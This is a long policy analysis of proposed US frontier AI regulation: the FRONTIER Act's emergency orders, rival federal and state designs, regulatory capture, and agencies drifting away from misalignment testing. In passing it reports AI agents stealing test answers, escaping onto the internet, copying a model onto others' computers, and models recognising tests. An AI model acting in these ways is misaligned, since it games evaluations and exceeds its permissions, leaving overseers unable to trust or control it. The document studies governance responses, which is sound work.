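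The conditions for using the power are demanding. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control. "Imminent" means present or impending. OpenAI's agents stole the answers to a test. The Secretary could have argued that agents with such skills might do far worse next time, but a hearing officer might well have disagreed.

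As milder measures, a verification organisation could recommend corrections, and the Attorney General could sue a developer that ignored its own safety framework. But neither the Under Secretary nor the Secretary would have clear power to order a developer to pause a test until it had fixed a leak. Such a modest order would have been the most useful one after OpenAI's alarm in June.

The bill also sends incident reports to the Under Secretary but lets only the Secretary issue an emergency order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. One can reasonably argue that shutting down a major company's product is a decision for someone with cabinet rank. But the Under Secretary, as the "owner", could see a disaster coming, advise action and be overruled, and the public might still blame the wrong person.

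### One route and no other

Under the FRONTIER Act, these orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue an official who tried another way.

This clause would end improvised actions like the June export order against Anthropic's models. If the Commerce Department's reason had been an imminent catastrophe, it would have had to use the new procedure, which requires a stated basis and allows for a hearing. But this might have helped Anthropic less than it seems. Its models were unavailable for 19 days, and a provisional order could have lasted that long. Courts could have heard only constitutional claims against it during that time.

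The clause is attractive because it makes one official accountable. If a dangerous model stayed in use, Congress would know that only the Secretary of Commerce could have stopped it on that ground. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon could not quietly run a rival process.

This arrangement is risky if the Secretary hesitates, because no other agency could act on the ground of preventing a catastrophe. Other agencies could still act for other reasons, such as deceptive advertising or unsound banking. An agency convinced of the danger would be tempted to cite a reason like these instead, and the developer could then challenge the action by arguing that preventing a catastrophe was the real reason.

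Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes a related complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn. The article calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Any law that removes improvised powers needs to replace them with a usable one. The FRONTIER Act provides one, but only for extreme cases.

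### From CAISI to a line of definitions

The sponsors changed their minds about who should be in charge. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have put CAISI, the existing testing centre, into law and had it license verification organisations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. In July they removed CAISI from the text and replaced its director with an Under Secretary. The only basis for that post was an entry in the list of definitions, which states that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint such a person.

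| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | Director of CAISI, appointed by the Secretary | Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary |
| Money | $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from verifiers and large developers | No sum authorised; fees cover only the cost of registering developers |
| Staff | CAISI's existing team, with power to pay experts above the normal civil service scale | No existing team and no special hiring powers |
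| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Secretary |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The $100 million would have been more than six times CAISI's budget. It was not guaranteed, because in the United States one law authorises spending and a separate one has to provide the money each year. An office without an authorised sum can still receive funds, but it enters the yearly budget negotiations in a weaker position.

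So the July bill gave the government stronger powers but provided less for the office that would have to support them. If that office had existed when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, someone would have had to read thousands of lines of logs after the report arrived, work out whether the agents were misaligned or only badly contained, and advise the Secretary. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment from a very large developer's verification organisation, but it doesn't give the office the right to test the model with its own staff. There may also be no licensed verifiers in the first year. CAISI's staff could do the analysis, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to ask them.

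Obernolte also sponsored the separate bill to put CAISI into law, which a House panel approved in June, Roll Call reported. The House Science Committee (2026) text would place a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the Commerce Department's standards institute within 60 days. If Congress passed both bills, Commerce would have a testing centre under one under secretary and a regulator under another. That could work well if the two shared staff and reports, but it would be odd to create an accountable institution and leave the department's best experts outside it.

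A revision in November replaced the Under Secretary with an assistant secretary whom the Senate would have to confirm. Assistant secretaries normally rank below under secretaries, but the position is probably stronger because a nominee has to answer senators' questions in public before starting, and senators who approved the appointment have some reason to follow the appointee's work. The July arrangement had been unusual, since the other under secretaries at Commerce go through confirmation.

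Appointment by the Secretary alone had also been open to a legal challenge. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint "inferior" officers, but the most senior officers need the Senate's consent. A developer facing a fine could have argued that an official who writes binding rules for a whole industry was too senior for the Secretary to appoint alone. The argument would probably have failed, because in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) the Supreme Court accepted a similar appointment where the Secretary could dismiss the officials and review their decisions. Litigation could still have delayed the first rules.

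Confirming a head often takes months, so if the 180-day deadlines stayed in the bill, a temporary head might have to write the most important rules. Confirmation would also do little for an official who had no budget. A better guide than the title to whether an institution is really in charge is how many people work there, whether they can examine a model without the developer's permission, and what they can order on the day they find a problem.

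The bill moved quickly in the House at first but then slowed. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. It had not become law by early December.

### Other owners that Congress has considered

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the lead role to the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a programme there to test the most advanced systems. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Unusually, the bill explicitly covers misalignment.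 Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended.

The Department of Energy is a fairly natural choice because its national laboratories look after the American nuclear arsenal. They have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long practice in testing dangerous things in secret, but much less experience of regulating private software companies. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill has not become law.

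Representative Ro Khanna has proposed an independent commission. Such commissions usually have several members, drawn from both parties and serving fixed terms, which makes it harder for one president or company to redirect them. The same features make them slow, so they are poorly suited to urgent decisions such as whether to suspend a model. Responsibility is also divided among the members, although each one's vote is normally on the record.

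On 19 November three House members announced the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives only an outline of the bill. Until there is legal text, nobody can tell whether the lead institution would have real or only nominal authority, because that depends heavily on details such as the clauses on appointments and funding. The same is true of the six principles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), which the committee's senior Democrat published in October.

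The largest proposed institution is the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. A cabinet department would have rank, a budget and a secretary who could be held accountable. But the bill would also ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, so members of Congress who want the department would have to accept the ban as well. The bill has not passed, and in November Casar described a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

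The idea of a dedicated office predates the incidents of 2026. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill mainly addressed people misusing AI to build weapons or attack computers, rather than misalignment. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

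### The state offices

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois passed while Congress debated. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

In California, developers normally have 15 days to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties, but neither the attorney general nor the office can order a company to withdraw a model. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers there will have 72 hours to report to the Office of AI Transparency, a more specialised body. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

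These offices are small, and a developer's worst incident may happen in a laboratory in another state or country. But they have a large advantage over the federal designs because they already exist. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The July text would not delay this preemption, but the federal reporting channel could take 180 days to open, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, a developer that lost control of a model might not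 have to report it to any state or federal office. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, a change that would require the sponsors to give up very little. Its comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office.

### The designs against the six jobs

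The table compares the July version of the FRONTIER Act with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the two state offices. The other federal proposals are too broad or not detailed enough to compare this way.

| Job | FRONTIER Act (July) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing failures | Reports within 72 hours; regular summaries on internal models | Government tests of advanced systems | Reports within 15 days or 72 hours |
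| Assessing them | Licensed private verifiers, for very large developers | Energy Department's own programme, with access to code and weights | No testing of their own |
| Setting rules | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Plan for permanent rules goes to Congress | Mostly in the statutes |
| Restricting a model | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | No release unless the developer takes part | No; penalties through the courts |
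| Responding to an emergency | Orders for 45 and then 90 days | No power to order a shutdown | No power over the model |
| Answering to the public | Yearly report on incidents; Congress hears of each order within three days | Energy Secretary reports to Congress | Summaries of incidents or yearly reports |

No design covers all six jobs well. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the best for finding out what is wrong with a model, and the FRONTIER Act is the best for acting on what is found. A legislator could combine the two by giving the FRONTIER Act's office its own testers and a right of access. All the designs are weak on repairing damage outside the developer's premises. A suspension order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly helping to break it, but it does nothing about copies of a model that agents have already placed on other people's computers.

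### Would a nuclear-style regulator stop the industry?

Opponents of a single regulator often cite nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975 and approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Opponents argue that an AI regulator with a similar outlook would demand proof of safety that no developer could supply. They say the industry would stall or move abroad, and the public would lose medicines and other benefits without knowing it. The White House's opposition to a new rulemaking body reflects some of the same worry.

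The more clearly the law makes one official responsible for approving AI models, the stronger that official's incentive to refuse. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will lose the job and be publicly blamed, while delaying a useful model by a year will probably draw complaints only from its developer. Supporters of a single accountable institution can't dismiss this problem, since they want someone to take the blame for failures.

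The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks, however. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. High interest rates, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and later cheap natural gas made things worse. Regulation added to the cost and the delays, but a more lenient commission could not have made utilities want reactors whose electricity they could not sell. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have more demand than they can easily serve.

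A more direct reply is that most of the designs do not closely resemble nuclear regulation. A reactor needs a licence before it runs, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer could release a model on the day it published its report, without waiting for approval. The government would have to justify any order to stop it, and such orders would expire. The stricter duties would apply to very few companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in the endorsements from Trahan's office, calls the approach "light-touch" and praises it for leaving the rest of the industry alone.

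The bill also tries to correct the official's incentives. It treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a regulator cannot consider the danger alone. This partly answers the objection but may go too far. Aviation regulators don't let an airline fly an aircraft of doubtful safety because the trip is important, but under the bill's standard, a developer that persuades its verifier that a model will bring enormous benefits could be allowed to take a substantial risk of catastrophe.

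Others openly defend something closer to the nuclear model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, like those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with examiners working inside the companies. Loss of control would be one of the hazards. A graded scale answers part of the objection, because a harmless model would need few safeguards and only the most dangerous would face the tightest controls. The paper responds to doubts about the government's ability to do this by saying that America has managed hard things before, which is encouraging but not much of an argument. It would also have the standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set the levels together within six months, which seems optimistic given the dispute over testing.

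In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders with the opposite fear, that Congress would leave too much to the companies. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They consider it too lenient to let developers write their own frameworks, even with minimum requirements.

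The June export order suggests that an industry without a regulator can still face sudden restrictions, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. A developer that fears an overcautious official might prefer one who has to give reasons and meet a deadline. Those requirements give the developer of a safe model considerable protection, but less if the official has no staff who can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In a crisis, the easiest course for that official is to suspend the model first and use the next 45 days to find out whether it is safe.

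## Whether one regulator is easier to capture than many

If one official decides whether to suspend a model, developers have a strong reason to influence that official. Critics of a single lead institution argue that a company or a president would have to win over only one office instead of ten. Supporters reply that a small office nobody watches is easier to win over than a prominent one. Which side is right depends more on whether each office can act without the others' consent than on how many offices there are.

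### How capture happens

Regulatory capture usually starts with concentrated gains, as the economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), and rarely requires a bribe. Suppose a testing rule would cost one developer $300 million and be worth two dollars to each of 300 million Americans. The rule is worth twice what it costs, but the developer will hire lobbyists to fight it, and hardly anyone will write to Congress over two dollars.

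Stigler also thought that industries often want regulation, because it can keep competitors out. He studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s and found they tended to be stricter where lorries competed more directly with railways.

The regulator also depends on the company for information. A frontier developer holds the training records and transcripts, and it employs most of the people who can interpret them. Officials who mainly hear the developer's account may come to share its view of what is normal, even if nobody means to mislead them. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, calls this cognitive capture and suggests that outside review, by courts or by Congress's auditors, can reduce it.

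Job moves between AI developers and their regulator can also lead to capture. An official who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to quarrel with it now, and one who has just left a developer may trust former colleagues too readily. Banning all such moves would leave the regulator short of people who have trained a large model.

If the agency still resists, the company can lobby the legislators who set the agency's budget or the minister who appoints its director. The agency's staff may learn that their inspection programme has lost its funding without ever hearing from the company.

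In *Protecting the Public Interest*, Bagley (2010) warned a Senate hearing that capture can look a lot like cooperation. If a regulator had asked OpenAI about the June alarm and accepted that it came from an ordinary security test, an outsider could hardly have told whether the regulator was captured, badly informed or making a reasonable judgment on the evidence it had.

### Capture by a government

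A government can also use a regulator for its own purposes, such as getting a friendly company's model approved quickly or holding up a critic's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation complained in June 2026 that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

The protections against the two kinds of capture are different. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, observes that an agency's right structure depends on what it is supposed to be independent from. She thought the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created the year before, would help test theories of agency design.

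Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly budget, so that banks could not cut off its money by lobbying legislators. Congress also allowed the president to dismiss the director only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump told the staff to stop nearly all their work and declined the bureau's next instalment of funding. Although the funding arrangement had protected the bureau from Congress, it did not stop the bureau's own director from refusing the money.

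A commission with several members is harder for a president to redirect, though this protection may be weaker than it used to be. In 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before their terms ended.

### The economic case for splitting regulators

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed mathematically how dividing the work among regulators could protect against capture by a firm. In the model, a regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature doesn't know, and may hide it in return for a share of the firm's gain. The legislature can prevent this by rewarding honest reports, but the reward must at least match what the firm would pay for silence.

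A regulator who knows everything about the firm knows how much the firm gains from the regulator's silence and can ask for nearly all of it in return. If two regulators each know only part, neither can be sure how much the firm stands to gain, so a regulator who wants to be certain of a deal has to ask for less. The legislature can then outbid the firm for less money.

Laffont and Martimort say this result holds as long as regulators make offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. It does not cover a regulator that demands more and risks the firm's refusal. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found in a related model that having two regulators reduced the firm's gains from its private information but also made the outcome less efficient.

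In Laffont and Martimort's model, dividing regulation protects against capture by keeping each regulator partly ignorant. This could make misalignment much harder to detect, because someone has to read reports from a hospital and a bank alongside the training records to recognise a common fault. A legislature could let several agencies read everything while giving each a separate decision to make, but it would then lose some of the protection against capture.

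### Illustration: whom the firm has to influence

In an invented example, a firm gains 100 from lax treatment, and influencing one regulator costs it 40, including lobbying, favours and the prospect of jobs.

| Arrangement | Whom the firm must influence | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner | 40 | 60 |
| Three regulators, each able to block lax treatment | All three | 120 | −20, so it does not try |
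| Three regulators who decide by majority | Any two | 80 | 20 |
| Three regulators who cost 40, 30 and 15, and the firm chooses which one supervises it | The cheapest | 15 | 85 |

Adding regulators helps protect the public when each can block lax treatment, but a firm may still profit from influencing them all. If lax treatment is worth 100 to the firm and three regulators cost 40, 30 and 15 to influence, the firm would pay 85 and come out 15 ahead. When the firm can choose its regulator, having several is worse than having one, because the firm will go to the weakest.

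American banks could once choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and so had a reason to attract them. The office also supervised Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. AI developers cannot pick a regulator so openly, but a company can avoid the medical device regulator by selling its hospital software for administration instead of diagnosis.

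The calculation also assumes that the firm has to win over each regulator separately. If all three answer to the same president, and influencing the president costs 60, the firm pays 60 instead of 120 and capture is worthwhile again. Ten federal agencies may therefore offer much less protection than they seem to. A state attorney general or the European Commission adds more protection, because neither answers to the president. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this protection by stopping states from imposing their own duties on developers.

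Blocking powers can serve a narrow interest too. A company that wants to keep a rival's model off the market needs to influence only one of the three regulators, and it would choose the one that costs 15.

Regulators also make honest mistakes, and the decision rule affects those too. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* distinguishes between accepting something bad and rejecting something good. Suppose each of two regulators wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and that they err independently. If both must approve, only 1% of dangerous models get through (0.1 × 0.1), but 19% of safe ones are refused (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either approval is enough, 19% of dangerous models get through and 1% of safe ones are refused. The better rule depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a needless refusal. But if both regulators rely on the same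 documents from the developer, they will often make the same mistake, and requiring a second approval adds little protection.

### Making one regulator harder to influence

A legislature can also keep a single owner and raise the cost of influencing it. If that cost were 110 instead of 40, the firm in the example would not try. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that lawyers had focused too much on whether a president could dismiss an agency's head. She identified five other features that help an agency withstand one-sided pressure from interest groups, including its funding source, limits on where its staff may work before and after their time there, and its ability to gather and publish information that the public will notice.

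An AI regulator would be safer funded by a levy on every large developer than by an annual appropriation, which an unfriendly committee can cut, or by fees like the thrift office's, which a developer could escape by switching regulators. Barring officials for a year or two from joining a developer they have supervised would weaken the temptation to favor a future employer without making recruitment impossible. Publishing test results may be the cheapest protection, because an agency that has announced a serious fault can't ignore it without the public noticing.

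Barkow also considers an agency's relations with other agencies and with the states. An industry can take its case to another federal agency if that agency can overrule the regulator. But if states can enforce the same law, they can act even when the federal regulator doesn't.

These measures work best on a new agency. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, Bagley points out that Congress may take a very long time to restructure an agency that is already captured. Politicians first need good information about where capture exists and then the will to act on it. Regular outside reviews would help them identify capture, but only if the reviewers can see the evidence the agency relied on.

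### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. An official who raised doubts about reactors therefore created a problem for colleagues trying to persuade utilities to buy them. In 1972 and 1973 the commission held long hearings on whether emergency cooling would work after a pipe broke. The hearings showed that some of the government's own experts had serious doubts and that the commission had done little to make those doubts public.

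Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. The country still had one main safety regulator for civilian reactors, but that regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over much of the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power since 1954. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new commission's work. The statute that created the new commission had removed the duty to promote nuclear power at once, but the staff's habits took longer to change. A government that told one AI office both to speed up American AI and to restrain dangerous models would be repeating the 1954 arrangement.

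### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on them. Collecting about $13 billion a year was the agency's most visible success, and strict safety enforcement could hinder it.

In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff who handled oil revenue had accepted gifts from companies, and that some had taken drugs and had sex with industry employees. A later report on an office in Louisiana described an inspector who checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

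On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Capture was only one reason for the failures of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and many of the inspectors lacked the training to question a company's engineers on deepwater drilling. An agency free of capture could also have missed the danger with so few inspectors.

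More than one authority was responsible for the rig, which was registered in the Marshall Islands. The Marshall Islands government left the rig's safety inspections to private firms, and the US Coast Guard later criticised it for doing so. A shipowner can choose where to register, much as the firm in the example chooses the regulator that costs 15.

By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the Minerals Management Service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed a cause of capture, the conflict between safety and income inside one agency, but all three bodies still answered to the same secretary. The split did not by itself produce a competent regulator. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

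### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation has one safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the closest of the three cases to AI. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because it could never hire enough specialists. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected which of its employees acted for the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

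The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions.

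Foreign regulators gave little protection before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because most had largely relied on the FAA's certificate. They mattered more after the second crash, when China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union a day later, while the FAA waited until the third day. Each foreign regulator could close its own airspace without American consent, so Boeing would have had to persuade all of them to keep the MAX flying everywhere.

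In 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but changed its incentives. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Going further would have been hard, because nobody outside Boeing knew the aircraft as well as Boeing did. In AI the shortage of outside experts is worse, and even the developer may not know what its model has learnt.

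### Few companies and fewer outside experts

AI has most of the conditions that make capture likely. A handful of companies would gain from lax treatment and can easily agree on what to ask for. They also hold the evidence a regulator would need, and CAISI's small staff has to deal with all of the companies. An AI regulator would probably recruit from them and lose staff back to them.

The small number of companies also makes favoritism harder to hide. OpenAI would notice if a regulator treated Anthropic leniently, and it has the money and experts to make a convincing complaint. But this check works only where the companies' interests differ. Neither would have much reason to object to a reporting rule that was too lenient on both.

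A regulator short of experts will be tempted to rely on private auditors. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the licensed verifiers that very large developers hire demand unredacted records at any time. It would also require the verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. These powers are substantial, but a verifier that uses them against a client may lose the contract. With perhaps half a dozen companies in the top tier, losing one client could cut a verifier's income by a sixth, and the other companies would know why it lost the contract.

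In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that pollution was within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories in this group then polluted less.

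A smokestack's emissions are easier to remeasure than a model's aims, so the same gain is not certain in AI. The government could still use the same basic method by collecting fees from developers, assigning each developer a verifier from the licensed list and having its own testers repeat a sample of the work. With few verifiers in the first years, the assignments could not be very random, but developers would not be choosing their own verifiers.

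The July bill has weaker safeguards. It would forbid verifiers from making material misrepresentations, leave the rules on conflicts of interest to the new office, and have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers are. That report could show that verifiers had become too close to their clients, though probably only after several bad audits. The November revision would add a check by having the Senate confirm the head of the new office, who supervises the verifiers. Senators could ask a nominee about past jobs at developers and demand a promise not to join one later, but confirmation alone wouldn't change who pays the verifiers.

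### The dispute over Amodei's plan

AI developers have proposed many of the rules that Congress is considering, which makes some critics suspect that capture has started before there is a regulator. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a way to control the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, as summarised in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases.

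David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture the same day. He argued that compliance costs are largely fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them but small companies making custom models cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million.

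EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks also objects to the proposed threshold at which the rules would start to apply, 10^25 computing operations, which he says is about a hundred times below the level of leading models. He had raised the same point in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

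This is a good objection to a low, fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies will eventually cross it. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which sets a higher threshold that the regulator can raise and reserves its expensive duties for the largest developers.

There are other reasons for suspicion. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. In September Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss slowing down together. Companies that agree to limit what they produce can raise prices and protect their market shares, whatever their reasons for agreeing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Sacks told Bloomberg the developers seemed to be bargaining over a basic duty to make their products safe (*白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026).

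Amodei rejects the idea that regulation always favours large companies. Fortune reported in August that he said the effect depends on the regulation's content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Parts of the November plan fit this description. A wait of 60 to 90 days hurts companies with a new model ready to use the most, and if the rule applied only at the frontier, smaller companies could use the time to catch up.

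The plan also leaves out two things that an industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Under such a law, a developer that had won over the federal regulator would still face state officials, courts and juries. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture. But Amodei's position is in tension with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn, which Hashim thought could make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

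Sacks would rely mainly on product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has an advantage here because a company has little hope of capturing every court in the country. But liability works only if victims know who harmed them, and the bystanders in the 2026 break-ins often did not. Amodei wants both regulation and liability.

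Some critics want strong rules but don't trust the developers to write them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but equally opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's September comparison of METR's evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can impose none. The November plan partly meets this objection, since it would write evaluators into law and let the government block a model.

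Anthropic would profit from rules that burden its competitors, and Sacks comes from venture capital, which profits when start-ups face fewer rules, so motives won't settle the dispute. Legislators can judge the text itself by asking who each clause would burden most, who chooses the auditor, and who else could act if the regulator did not. Sacks and Amodei are closer on the auditor than they seem. In the September interview, Sacks called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of every AI company.

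They still disagree more about small developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold high enough to exempt every start-up would also exempt those models, but one low enough to cover them would impose the fixed costs that Sacks describes. Congress could require small developers only to report serious incidents, which would cost them little until something went wrong.

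## How an agency's work moves away from misalignment

An agency can neglect misalignment even if no company or politician has captured it. Its staff may gradually do more of the work that brings money and praise, and less of everything else. Nobody has to decide on this mission drift, so it can continue for years before anyone objects.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer rewards a task that is easy to measure, workers move effort to it from tasks that are hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to spend time on pupils' curiosity. An employer who values both tasks may do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

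Eric Biber, a law professor, applied similar reasoning to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency with several goals tends to underperform on those that are hard to measure and conflict with its measurable goals. The US Forest Service, for instance, could measure its timber sales far more easily than the harm to wildlife.

Hacking skills are easier to test for than misalignment, because a model either breaks into a practice network or doesn't. When a tester looks for misalignment and finds none, the model may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the test. An agency would find it hard to defend its budget with such an ambiguous result.

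### Illustration: a hundred hours of testing

A hypothetical agency has 100 hours of staff time, and the same staff can work on either cyber testing or misalignment. The officials who set its budget give it 1 point of credit for each hour of cyber testing and 0.2 points for each hour on misalignment. The agency tries to earn as much credit as possible.

Suppose an agency has 100 hours and earns 1 point of credit for each hour on other work and 0.2 points for each hour on misalignment. If it spends m hours on misalignment, its credit is (100 − m) + 0.2m, or 100 − 0.8m. Each hour on misalignment lowers its credit by 0.8 points, so an agency that maximizes credit spends none. If a law reserves 30% of the hours for misalignment, the agency spends exactly 30, because a thirty-first would lower its credit further.

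| Arrangement | Hours on cyber testing | Hours on misalignment | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve, misalignment earns 0.2 an hour | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No reserve, misalignment earns 0.9 an hour | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 hours reserved, misalignment earns 0.2 an hour | 70 | 30 | 76 |

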